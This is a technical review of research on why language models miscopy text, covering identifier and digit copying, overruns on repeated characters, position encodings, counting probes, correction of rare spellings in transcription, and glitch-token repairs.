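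Structured identifiers can be harder to copy than random ones. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) lists identifiers that software tools show to AI agents, including random UUIDs (version 4) and time-based ones (version 7). The first eight hexadecimal digits of a version 7 UUID change only about once every 65 seconds, so records created within a minute of each other may share those digits. An attention head that matches only those digits can't distinguish the records. If it attends to the wrong one, the model may copy another record's identifier perfectly, and the mistake would be very hard to notice.

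### Lists of long decimals

Haque and colleagues tested eleven models on 28-digit decimals such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. The models had to write Python code that assigned each number to its own variable. In one version of the task, the code only had to declare the variables, while in the other it also had to add them up without using a list. Across both versions, 41% of the runs on 100 numbers were perfect, but none of the 4,400 runs on 300 or 500 numbers were.

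This table shows the average share of numbers that seven of the models reproduced exactly:

| Model | 100 numbers | 300 numbers | 500 numbers | Runs on 500 numbers with none correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 73.9% | 35.9% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.9% | 52.9% | 25.9% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.7% | 23.2% | 1.5% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.7% | 11.3% | 1.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.4% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 80% |
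| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 236B | 44.8% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 63.5% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 36.4% | 13.4% | 4.8% | 45% |

Many of these failures probably have little to do with copying digits. The suspected limit on output length would explain why no run on the long lists was perfect. GPT-OSS 120B reproduced at most 269 numbers from the lists of 300 and at most 271 from the lists of 500. If random slips had been the main problem, the best run on the longer lists should have contained more correct numbers, so the nearly identical maximums look much more like the result of a fixed limit.

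The token counts fit this explanation. Split into groups of three digits, each number takes 11 tokens. If the variable name and the rest of the line take another four, 270 lines take 4,050 tokens, just under the common limit of 4,096. That could be a coincidence, and Haque and colleagues say that without the output lengths they can't prove the answers were cut off. But if there was such a limit, no model could have completed a list of 300, however well it copied.

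Many runs also failed completely, with no correct numbers in 45% of the runs on 300 numbers and 57% of those on 500. A wrong digit spoils only one number, so occasional slips can't explain this. On the lists of 300, GPT-OSS 20B copied 214 numbers correctly in its median run but none in a quarter of its runs.

Haque and colleagues think that such models lose track of their place in the list. Another possibility worth checking is that the software cut off long prompts, so the models never received some of the numbers. A list of 500 numbers takes about 15,000 tokens when each digit is a separate token.

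Unwanted reformatting may explain some of the failures on short lists, because a number that a model rounded or wrote in scientific notation counted as missing. Six of the eleven models, including Mistral Large and the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-V2, never produced a perfect list of 100 numbers, while Llama 3.2, with only 3 billion parameters, produced one in 94.5% of its runs. Since the larger models are unlikely to be so much worse at retrieving digits, they may have shortened the list or changed the numbers' format. Haque and colleagues suggest that training models to give concise, helpful answers could encourage this.

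The scoring can't settle the question, because it only checks whether each number appears somewhere in the output. A number with one wrong digit counts the same as a missing number. Two numbers that have swapped places still count as correct, and so does a number with an extra digit at either end, since it still contains the correct string.

GPT-OSS 120B made no detectable error in about 200 runs on lists of 100 numbers, or about 560,000 digits in total. This is the clearest evidence about the digits themselves, and it shows that at least one model can copy long random numbers very reliably when the list is short enough.

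### Random letters

Guo and colleagues found in October 2026 that leading models copy random letters almost perfectly, in a test with strings of up to 3,000 letters. This is compatible with Haque's results. The longest strings in that test were about the length of Haque's lists of 100 numbers, which contain 2,800 digits, and the best models did very well on both. Haque's lists of 300 and 500 numbers contain 8,400 and 14,000 digits, far more than the longest string that Guo and colleagues used.

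Random letters are also somewhat easier to match than random digits. If each character is one token, a model needs seven letters of context, or nine digits, to bring the expected number of repeats in a 3,000-character string below 0.01. The result for letters is therefore encouraging for hashes and numbers, but models may not copy them as accurately.

### Substitutions, omissions and swaps

If a model copies 7f3a9c2e as 7f3ac2e, four of the eight positions no longer match, although the model left out only the 9. To find the actual error, Kutomanov recommends first aligning the two strings, which a program can do by inserting gaps until as many characters as possible line up.

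In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used this method on copies of scrambled Latin filler text, with about 500 tokens per paragraph. They tested versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 and recorded where each insertion, deletion or substitution began. They called a source token ambiguous if different tokens followed it in different places. Almost every error began at an ambiguous token. Some insertions grew so long that the model never resumed copying the source.

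Position errors should produce this pattern, and it is good evidence that repeated contexts cause mistakes in large models. But filler text reuses a small stock of words, so ambiguous tokens are common and many errors would start at them by chance, which makes the pattern less striking. Veitsman and colleagues also left out answers whose length differed greatly from the source's, so their results describe near-copies, not the kind of collapse that Haque and colleagues found.

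The models also had to copy lists of shortened commit hashes, which identify saved versions of a program's code, in the original or reverse order. Llama 3 models copied the hashes almost perfectly in the original order but did worse in reverse. The Qwen models couldn't do the task in either order. Because the hashes were the same in both orders, the difference suggests that Llama's errors came mainly from finding the next hash rather than copying it.

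Veitsman and colleagues warn that long hash keys and DNA sequences could cause similar errors. The risk should be much greater for DNA because it has only four letters. If each character is one token, a model needs a context of 12 letters before repeats of that context become rare (fewer than 0.01 expected) in a random 500-letter sequence, but only five characters in a 64-character hash.

An older benchmark, *StringLLM* (2024), also suggests that hashes are not the hardest strings. Of the ten models tested, six scored best on hashes and eight scored worst on other random strings. However, the benchmark covers string processing in general, so it provides little evidence about exact copying.

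No one appears to have published separate counts of substitutions, omissions and swaps for UUIDs, hashes and keys. These counts would help show which step of copying fails. A missing or repeated stretch, or an identifier swapped with another from the same list, would suggest a position error. An isolated wrong character would more likely suggest a reading or writing failure, especially if the surrounding context occurred only once.

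## Copying long runs of the same character

Position errors are easiest to isolate in a string such as 300 copies of the letter b, because the tokens are familiar and only their number is hard to copy. Almost every short stretch of context in such a run is identical, whereas a short stretch in a random string usually occurs only once.

Suppose a model is copying a run of 300 b's, each its own token, and an induction head attends equally to every position in the source that follows three b's. Of these 298 positions, 297 hold another b and one holds the end-of-input marker. The marker therefore gets about 0.3% of the attention, and the model writes another b. The match is the same after the model has written 300 letters as after 30, so matching alone would never end the copy.

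### Overruns, truncations and empty answers

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on strings of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 lowercase letters. They ran 50 trials for each length with each of three types of string:

- random letters;
- blocks of one repeated letter, averaging about 100 letters per block;
- a single letter throughout.

All four models did much worse on long repetitive strings than on random letters. The paper shows three of Qwen3.5's answers to single-letter strings of length 300. One ran far past the end, one stopped early and one was empty.

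Qwen3.5 gave empty answers in 69 of 250 trials with single-letter strings, 43 of 250 with blocks and none with random letters. Repetition clearly triggers these failures, but they probably have some cause other than the model losing its place, which can explain extra or missing letters but hardly explains an empty answer.

The single-letter results also cover fewer distinct strings than there were trials. Only 26 such strings exist at each length, so 50 random draws include about 22 of them.

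BPE complicates these tests because it merges runs of letters. OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token "bbbb". A run of 302 needs at least one token of a different length, because 302 isn't divisible by four. A model that writes one "bbbb" too many adds four letters. Block sizes can differ for other letters and other tokenizers, depending on which runs are in the vocabulary.

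Random strings rarely contain the token "bbbb", so copying them correctly doesn't prove that a model can copy that token. But a model that keeps writing b's past the end of the run can evidently read and write b's.

### Repeated patterns

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models had to copy strings made up of two different symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 symbols long, and rewrite lists of simulated measurements as Python lists. Some of the measurements followed regular waves, as real sensor data might. Accuracy fell as the strings grew longer, often to well below 50%.

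Context is much less distinctive when a string uses only two symbols. In a random string of 3,000 zeros and ones, a model needs 29 symbols of context to make repeats rare, compared with seven for random letters. Many of the strings Wen and colleagues used were more repetitive than a random string.

They also tested repetition separately from length by making every string 1,000 symbols long. They built each string by repeating a pattern of four to ten symbols, then changed each symbol with a certain probability. The more copies of the pattern remained intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly. This held for all three models and every pattern length tested.

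### Small models trained to copy

Guo and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on copying alone, with one token per letter, which rules out merged tokens as the cause. The training strings had up to 2,000 letters. About 80% consisted of blocks, 10% were random and 10% repeated a single letter.

The models differed mainly in their position encoding, the method that tells a transformer where tokens are:

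- **RoPE**, the standard choice in current language models, rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so attention scores can depend on the distance between tokens.
- **ALiBi** lowers the attention score as distance grows.
- **Hard-ALiBi** limits some heads to the last few tokens and leaves the others without position information.
- **Sinusoidal encoding** adds a different vector to the embedding at each position.
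- **VO rotation** rotates the vectors that attention returns.

This table shows the share of strings of about 1,990 letters that each type of model copied perfectly, including the stop, averaged over three training runs:

| Position encoding | Random letters | Blocks | Single letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0% | 4.9% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
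| Hard-ALiBi | 100% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Sinusoidal | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| VO rotation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These lengths were within the training range, so the failures don't come from strings being longer than those in training. The RoPE results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 36.7 points. For three runs, that implies one at about 68% and two below 10%. A RoPE model can apparently learn to copy many of these strings, but often doesn't.

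Wen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different approach. They prove that a two-layer RoPE transformer can copy any string of two symbols, up to a length that depends on how large its weights may be. But they think training instead favors a mixture of two methods, tracking positions and matching local context. The first works poorly on unfamiliar lengths and the second on repetitive strings.

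In the same study, when a RoPE model miscopied a string of 100 symbols, a head in its last layer attended to the correct position but also, at regular intervals, to wrong positions nearby. This is direct evidence of a position error, though the model was very small.

### When one more letter changes nothing

Attention computes a weighted average, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. The length of a run can still affect the result through other tokens, such as the start marker. If the marker and every letter get the same weight, the marker's share is 1/301 after 300 letters and 1/302 after 301. The difference is only 0.000011, but in exact arithmetic it stays above zero however long the run is.

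But computers round their results. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, a program that keeps adding 1 gets stuck at 256, because the format cannot store 257 and the sum rounds back to 256.

Guo and colleagues build an impossibility proof on this effect:

1. Every b enters the model with the same input embedding, which contains no information about position.
2. Each attention head adds up the contributions of earlier tokens from left to right, rounding after each addition. A number stored in p bits has at most 2^p possible values, so adding the same amount repeatedly must stop changing the sum after at most 2^p additions.
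3. From that point on, the layer gives every further b in the run the same vector.
4. The next layer then receives a long series of identical vectors, so its sums also stop changing, somewhat later in the run. The same happens in every layer above it.
5. After the last layer, one more b leaves all the logits exactly as they were.

If the model correctly writes the last b of a long copy, the logits at the next step are the same as at the previous step, so it writes another b instead of stopping and continues until it reaches its length limit. Otherwise, it made a mistake before completing the copy.

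The length beyond which further repeats can't matter is at most

κ = (n₁ + 2^p) + (n₂ + 2^p) + … + (n_D + 2^p)

for a model with D layers. Here n₁ is the distance beyond which position no longer affects attention scores in the first layer, and so on for the other layers. Making the model wider doesn't change κ. If κ grows more slowly than the longest string the model is designed for, then sufficiently large designs must fail on some single-letter strings.

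The proof covers models without a position encoding, Hard-ALiBi with limited windows, and a version of ALiBi that computes its penalty by repeated rounded addition. It doesn't cover standard RoPE, sinusoidal encoding or the ordinary version of ALiBi used in the experiment, though all three still failed.

The proof may not explain the experimental results, even for the models it covers. With six layers, 16-bit numbers and no position encoding, κ is 393,216, far more than 2,000 letters. Sums can stop increasing much earlier, as the bfloat16 example shows, but software often adds numbers in 32-bit precision, where repeatedly adding 1 stops increasing the sum only at about 16.8 million. The proof shows that a certain kind of model can't succeed at every length, and the overruns of deployed models only resemble the failure it predicts.

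*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker result that does cover RoPE. As a run of one token grows without limit, the model's vector for the last token approaches the vector it would compute for that token alone. The proof doesn't establish the length at which the difference becomes too small to use. In Llama 2, the paper reports that the first attention layer's output after 500 repeats was already close to its output for a single token. That layer normally distinguishes the first token of a text from the rest, but in a long run it treats later repeats like a first token.

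Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) had noticed related problems in an older model, Gemini 1.5. In *Transformers need glasses!*, they asked it for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero. By about 300 digits, it had begun to answer "one". When asked to count the ones in a row of about 100 or more, it often answered 100. They suggested that it was estimating the number instead of counting.

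### Giving each position a distinct mark

VO rotation, the only encoding to achieve perfect scores in the copying experiment, records how far each letter is from a marker. For source letters, this is the marker at the start of the source, and for copied letters it is the marker that opens the copy. Each head in the first layer attends to the marker and rotates the vector it returns by an angle that repeats after a prime number of steps. The four heads use the primes 5, 7, 11 and 13, so together they encode the remainders when the distance is divided by each prime:

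| Distance from the marker | Divided by 5 | Divided by 7 | Divided by 11 | Divided by 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 301 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

By the Chinese remainder theorem, no two distances below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 share all four remainders. After writing 300 letters, the model can look for the source position with the remainders in the lower row. It finds the end-of-input marker there and stops if the source has 300 letters, or finds the next letter if the source is longer. This rule handles both copying and stopping without comparing letters. Adding primes extends the range quickly, since the product of the first ten primes exceeds six billion.

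Guo and colleagues trained these models on strings of at most 2,000 letters, yet the models copied 98% to 99.8% of strings of 2,008 to 5,000 letters, depending on the type of string. The remainders start to repeat after 5,005 letters, and at 5,008 letters accuracy fell to 0.35% on random strings and 25% on blocks. This sudden drop is strong evidence that the models use the remainders.

Results were less predictable for strings of one repeated letter. At 5,008 letters, the three models correctly copied 73%, 91% and 3% of them. Mistaking one b for another b doesn't change the output, so a model fails on these strings only if it confuses a letter with the end marker.

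The models had only two layers and learned only to copy, so it is not yet known whether VO rotation would work as well in a language model. Wen and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on web text to test a different remedy, an encoding called 2D-RoPE. It gives each token a row and a column and starts a new row at every line break. If the copy begins on a new line, each letter is in the same column as its source, or a constant number of columns away. With ordinary RoPE, the distance between a letter and its source depends on the length of the string.

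After further training on strings of up to about 1,000 symbols, the largest 2D-RoPE model copied 92% of strings of about 4,000 symbols from the same source, while the RoPE model copied none. The models were otherwise the same, so position information must explain much of this difference. Their scores on common-sense questions were similar. The method depends on a line break between the original string and its copy, although Wen and colleagues also tested a version that learns where to start new rows.

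### Counts that don't reach the answer

A model could also copy too many characters because it has the necessary information but doesn't use it. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) found signs of this in counting, a related task. Venkatesh asked five small Llama and Qwen models how often "apple" appeared in a list that repeated it ten times. Two Qwen models answered correctly, the third answered 8, and the two Llama models answered 8 and 14.

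Venkatesh then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a number from a model's internal vectors. In the smaller Llama model, the probe recovered the number of repeats almost perfectly at every layer after the embeddings, including the layer where the wrong answer became the leading one. A feed-forward block in that layer, which processes each position separately, changed the leading answer from 12 to 8 for every list length shown from 8 to 15 words.

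Disabling the block changed the answer for lists of 12 and 15 words from 8 to 16 but never corrected it. In the larger Llama model, replacing the output of a similar block with an average changed the answer for a list of ten words from 14 to 11. These blocks affect the answer, but they can't be the only cause of the error.

The probe results are also less conclusive than they look. Every extra "apple" made the prompt one token longer, so the probe may have measured the length of the prompt rather than a count of apples. In the smaller model, the leading answer was already 12 for lists of 8 to 15 words before the block changed anything. So even if the vectors contained the right count, it wasn't in a form that the output layer could use.

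Whether the models miscount also depends on format. The larger Llama model and the failing Qwen model answered correctly once commas were added between the words, and the smaller Llama model correctly counted ten repeated ones or zeros. The errors therefore don't come from a general inability to count repeats, at least in lists this short.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when Llama, Qwen and Gemma models count the letters in a word. The models were about as accurate as guessing among three options, even though probes could recover the count from their early and middle layers. Late layers lowered the score of the correct answer.

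Neither study tested copying. A model can stop a copy correctly without writing a number, but it must compare how much it has written with the length of the source. Given the counting results, some overruns could begin after the model has obtained this information, and a better position encoding alone might not prevent those.

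## Why rare spellings are copied as common ones

A model can keep its place in the source and still get a spelling wrong. When asked to repeat a sentence that contains "prios", it may write "priors". It may also replace an unusual name or an old spelling with the common form. The tokens in these strings are usually well trained, and the model can write them elsewhere. But it has also learned which word normally comes next, and that word competes with the one in the source.

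### Two contributions to a logit

Since the final vector is the sum of everything the layers have added, a token's logit has two parts:

logit(v) = copying(v) + expectation(v)

The copying part comes from attention heads that retrieve the token from the source. The expectation part is what the model would predict from the surrounding text without retrieving anything. This split is a simplification, because the output of later layers can depend on what the copying heads retrieved.

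Suppose the rare and the common spelling are the only candidates, and the context favors the common one by 1,000 to 1. That is a lead of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for differences between logits when probabilities use natural logarithms). If the copying heads favor the rare spelling by 6 nats, the common one still leads by 0.9:

P(common) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.9) ≈ 0.71

| Copying evidence for the rare spelling | Probability of the common spelling |
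|---|---|
| 0 nats | 99.9% |
| 6 nats | 71% |
| 6.9 nats | 50% |
| 9 nats | 11% |
| 12 nats | 0.6% |

A model that always picks the most probable token would get this word wrong every time with 6 nats of copying evidence and right every time with 12. If it samples instead, with a 0.6% chance of error per word, a text with 100 such words would have about a 46% chance of containing at least one that was changed to the common spelling.

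A model's expectations about what comes next help it copy ordinary text, which is probably why Pythia models copied text less accurately once its words were shuffled. These expectations hurt only where the source departs from what is likely. They neither help nor hurt with random letters, so the near-perfect copies of 3,000 random letters described earlier don't show how accurately a model will copy "prios", but they do allow a rough estimate. If each letter is one token and a model copies 3,000 of them perfectly nine times out of ten, its error rate is about 1 in 30,000 per letter. With 25 equally likely wrong letters, achieving that rate requires about 13.5 nats of copying evidence for the correct letter. Given the same evidence, a model that otherwise preferred a common spelling by 1,000 to 1 would wrongly write it about 0.13% of the time. However, the copying heads may contribute less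 in ordinary prose than in random strings.

The tokenizer determines where the model has to choose between the two spellings. For example, if " priors" is a single token but the tokenizer splits " prios" into " pri" and "os", the model chooses between " priors" and " pri". Once it has written " pri", it is unlikely to continue with "ors", because the tokenizer never produces that pair. If both spellings start with the same token, the model chooses between them at the first token that differs.

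This is a writing failure, but unlike an untrained token, " pri" could win easily in another sentence.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Some of the heads that copy text may not preserve its exact spelling. Feucht and colleagues distinguish token heads, which are ordinary induction heads, from concept heads, which copy a whole word or name as a unit. They identified concept heads as follows:

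1. Write a random sequence followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing" (w, ax, wing).
2. Repeat the random sequence and the first token of the word, "w".
3. Run the model on this prompt and on a second version with different tokens in the first half.
4. Take one head's output from the first run, at the position just before the final "w", and insert it at the same position in the second run.
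5. Measure how much this raises the probability that "ax" comes next.

A head's concept score is the average increase over 1,024 names and other terms:

concept score = average of [P(second token, with the insertion) − P(second token, without it)]

A head that copies one token at a time would promote "w" at the position of the insertion, and the prompt already contains that token. If a head's output there makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head has probably carried information about the whole word. The researchers ranked token heads with the test on random tokens described earlier. As a check, they measured the effect on the second of two random tokens. The largest increases were at most a third as large as those for words, so concept heads don't simply copy several tokens at a time.

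The two kinds of head also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to "window", the next token in the source, while its concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the word.

To see what each kind contributes, Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten items and had them complete a second list. They disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their outputs with averages from random documents, and used 1,024 prompts for each task. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

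| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copy English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translate words, or give synonyms or antonyms | Unaffected | Accuracy drops |

Another experiment suggests that concept heads carry meaning rather than spelling. The researchers recorded these heads' outputs while Llama-2-7b translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child".

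A model that relies on such heads should keep the meaning of a text but lose some of its wording. This happened when the researchers disabled 32 token heads, as in the earlier example of "my comments on his lines". The effect also appeared in program code, where Llama-3-8b replaced a four-line loop with a single line that did the same job. Llama-2-7b wrote a line that looked similar but did something else.

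Pythia-6.9b fits the account less well. Disabling its token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. With 32 disabled, it copied the start of the sentence correctly, then wrote new text about agreeing with the comments. With only 16 disabled and a longer start to the copy provided, it reproduced the sentence almost exactly. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but they point out that Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, so its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated. They aren't fully separate in OLMo-2-7b either, where disabling concept heads also reduced the copying of random tokens.

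This evidence doesn't show that concept heads cause intact models to change rare spellings. An intact model still has its token heads, and the experiments didn't include misspelled words. The list tasks also scored only the first token of each word, so a copy that began correctly but ended in a different spelling would have passed. To test the explanation directly, researchers could give an intact model a sentence containing "prios" and measure how much each group of heads adds to the logits of "prios" and "priors". They could also check whether concept heads produce the same output for both words, in which case those heads would support the common spelling.

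### Larger models that corrected more

An early measurement of the error comes from a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a winning entry called Resisting Correction, which has 7,344 examples. Each prompt contains an instruction to repeat the input, some sentences repeated correctly, and a new sentence with something unusual in it, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." In this example, the prompt supplies the copy up to "follow", and the test checks whether the model gives " prios" or " priors" the higher probability.

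Small models usually chose the exact copy, and larger ones failed more often. The trend reversed at the largest sizes in a few model families, but DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model did better than its smallest. In a published example, GPT-4 also corrected the spelling instead of copying it exactly.

Some of the sentences were famous quotations with one word changed, or contained a plural in place of a singular. The correct answer can then be an ordinary word, normally spelled, that is unlikely in that context. The problem therefore extends beyond rare spellings, and a model may also miscopy a misquotation that someone wants to preserve.

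McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger expectations about grammatical sentences. That would mean the contribution from expectation grew faster than the contribution from copying evidence as the models became larger. The test can't confirm this because it measured only the final probabilities, which combine both contributions.

The trend was also easy to change. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that a single demonstration in the prompt made the curves for all the contest's inverse scaling tasks flat or U-shaped. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) repeated Resisting Correction with Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. All three became more accurate when they reasoned for longer, so they must have made some errors with short reasoning. Longer reasoning might help by letting the model note the odd spelling before it writes the copy, which would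 make that spelling less unexpected.

### Transcribing altered words

The most detailed recent measurements come from models that transcribe images of text. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 one-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean by scrambling the letters inside words or by replacing letters with similar-looking or random ones. They rendered the pages as clear images and had 15 systems transcribe them, without telling the systems about the changes.

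This table covers scrambled English words. The last column multiplies the other two, so it is approximate.

| System | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of these errors that restored the original word | Restored, as a share of all scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0% | 31% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
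| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages in the middle column must be shares of the errors, because the categories add up to 100% and don't include correct transcriptions. The paper's text presents them as shares of all altered words. olmOCR restored the original word in 59% of its errors, or fewer than 3% of all scrambled words.

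Tesseract, a traditional text-recognition program that has no large language model, never restored a word. This supports the idea that the language model causes the corrections. Gemini-3-Flash shows that a general-purpose model can avoid them too. Model size doesn't explain the differences in any simple way. In both Qwen families tested at several sizes, every model larger than 2 billion parameters lost more accuracy than the 2-billion-parameter model, but the loss did not keep growing with size.

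In a second experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B had to read out one highlighted word per page. It restored the usual spelling in 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of those with similar-looking letters, but in none of the words made of random letters. The two contributions predict this, because a random string has no common form to compete with it. The model corrected words of four to six letters most often (8% to 10%) and never corrected any of the 138 words of eight letters or more. Scrambling moves more letters in a long word, so the source gives stronger evidence against the usual spelling. But the whole pattern rests on 20 restored words, and with only 138 long words, the true rate for them could still be around 2%.

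Lee and colleagues also compared the model's internal vectors for the altered and original pages. Of the 20 restored words, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the last layer's output had changed least. They conclude that the model restores a word when the alteration barely changes its internal representation. But they took these vectors at the position where the model is about to write its answer. If it is about to write the original word, its vector there will resemble the one for the original page. The similarity may therefore be an effect of the model's choice of word rather than its cause.

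They also argue that the model detects the altered word, because on average it pays more attention to that word than to the original. But most of the words in that average were ones the model did not restore. In the quarter that contained nearly all the restored words, attention to the altered word was slightly lower than elsewhere, so weaker retrieval could still be part of the cause.

A bias toward common spellings can't be the only cause of copying errors. When a page contained scrambled words, Qwen3-VL-4B also made errors in 2.9% of the unaltered words, up from 0.4% on clean pages, even though the usual spelling was correct for those words.

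Copying from an image is harder than copying from text because the model has to recognize the letters first. With text, the model receives the exact tokens, so it should have stronger evidence for the original spelling and correct it less often. These experiments don't measure the size of these differences.

### Old spellings and names

Historical documents contain many correct words that look like mistakes. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) used language models to correct text that other programs had extracted from scanned pages. One model changed the correct Latin "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores", and the paper reports similar changes to archaic terms and historical names. Adding a language model made every pipeline worse by edit distance, which counts the characters that differ from the true text. Because the models were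 asked to correct the text, these changes show more about which forms they tend to produce than about how well they copy.

Such corrections do the most harm when the text is already accurate. In a competition on repairing scanned historical text (*ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, 2026), language models helped most with text of moderate to poor quality. Cleaner text had fewer errors to fix, so small unnecessary edits could outweigh the gains.

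*When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) found that models transcribing historical Uruguayan documents corrected some spelling mistakes and kept others. This would be expected if the outcome depends on the relative logits of the common spelling and the spelling in the source, since both the strength of the model's prediction and the clarity of the source vary from word to word.

Models can also err toward older spellings. In *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025), models transcribing 18th-century Russian books often added obsolete characters that weren't on the page. GPT-4o did so in 59% of the files. An old-looking page probably makes old letters more likely, even ones from the wrong period. The source spelling therefore competes with the form that seems likely in context, which may not be the most common form overall.

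There is little direct evidence about names. A rare variant of a common name, such as "Jonh" for "John", should be especially easy to miscopy, because the surrounding sentence suits both spellings equally well. When the name is repeated, the first copy could affect later ones. A correct copy gives the model another place from which to retrieve the rare spelling, but if it writes "John" first, it may repeat that mistake. This would be simple to test with documents in which an unusual name occurs several times.

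### Training that rewards correction

The other main explanation is that models correct typos because developers train them to give polished answers. Someone who asks an assistant to repeat a sentence may well be happy to have a typo fixed, and human raters may prefer the corrected version. Developers may not agree on the goal. *State-Conditioned Visual Evidence Retrieval for Fine-Grained Perception in Document Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether models that read text from images should correct spelling errors or reproduce them.

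The best evidence for this explanation is that performance on Resisting Correction fell more steeply with model size in two families that had additional training. Anthropic trained one with human feedback, and OpenAI trained the other on highly rated answers. But McKenzie and colleagues didn't put the prompts into the dialogue format that Anthropic's models were trained to expect, which may have affected that family's results. In related work, Zheng and colleagues found that when text is tokenized unusually, base models imitate the supposed misspellings, while instruction-tuned models write normally.

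Post-training can explain at most part of the problem, because many of the models that got worse with size had only been trained to predict text. It could contribute by raising the logits of standard spellings. That increase would be part of the expectation, so the same arithmetic would apply.

If models merely misunderstood what users want, a clear instruction should nearly eliminate the errors. Lee and colleagues told two Qwen models that the page might contain typos and that they must not correct anything. This table shows how many percentage points each kind of alteration added to the word error rate:

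| Model | Alteration | Ordinary prompt | Told not to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Scrambled | 2.04 | 1.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Similar letters | 2.05 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Random letters | 1.69 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Scrambled | 1.48 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Similar letters | 1.63 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Random letters | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The instruction removed between a third and a half of the added errors, so misunderstanding may account for some of them. But it helped about as much with random letters, which have no usual spelling to restore, so it must also have improved the transcriptions in some other way. It also raised Qwen3-VL's error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

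Stronger models can often override such habits when asked. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions that conflict with conventions they learned in training, and one of its eight categories is "Intentional Textual Flaws". Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7 in that category with reasoning turned on, compared with 67.2 overall. This suggests that models correct text partly by default and that instructions can change this, though including flaws on request is a different task from copying a particular flaw.

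A better test would give the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model the same sentences and explicitly ask for an exact copy, in a format that suits each version. If the base version replaced rare spellings with common ones just as often, post-training could hardly be the main cause. If only the tuned version did so, the reward-based explanation would be much more convincing.

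## What repairs reveal about the cause

A repair that changes only one part of the copying process tests whether that part contributed to the failure. If a model can copy a token after someone changes only the token's input embedding, that embedding was probably part of the problem. But some repairs affect several steps at once, and even a high success rate is then weak evidence about the cause.

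In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues used tests of repetition, spelling and length to find glitch tokens in ten models, then compared four repairs on those tokens. The fix rate is the share of these tokens that pass all three tests after repair. In a separate task, five of the models had to make exact copies of whole sentences that each contained a randomly chosen glitch token.

| Repair | What it changes | Mean fix rate | Sentences copied exactly |
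|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 39.5% |
| GlitchProber | Unusual activations in later layers | 24.63% | 41.3% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.39% | 47.0% |
| GlitchCleaner | Weights in later layers, only when a glitch token is present | 70.73% | 53.8% |
| GlitchPatch | The tokens that the model receives | 85.10% | 65.7% |

### Changing the embedding

GlitchEdit, from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of one to ten normal tokens near it. If e is the original embedding and ē is the average of the neighbors, the mixture is

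e_new = (1 − α)e + αē

Without training the model, the program tries values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeps a mixture only if the model's behavior improves.

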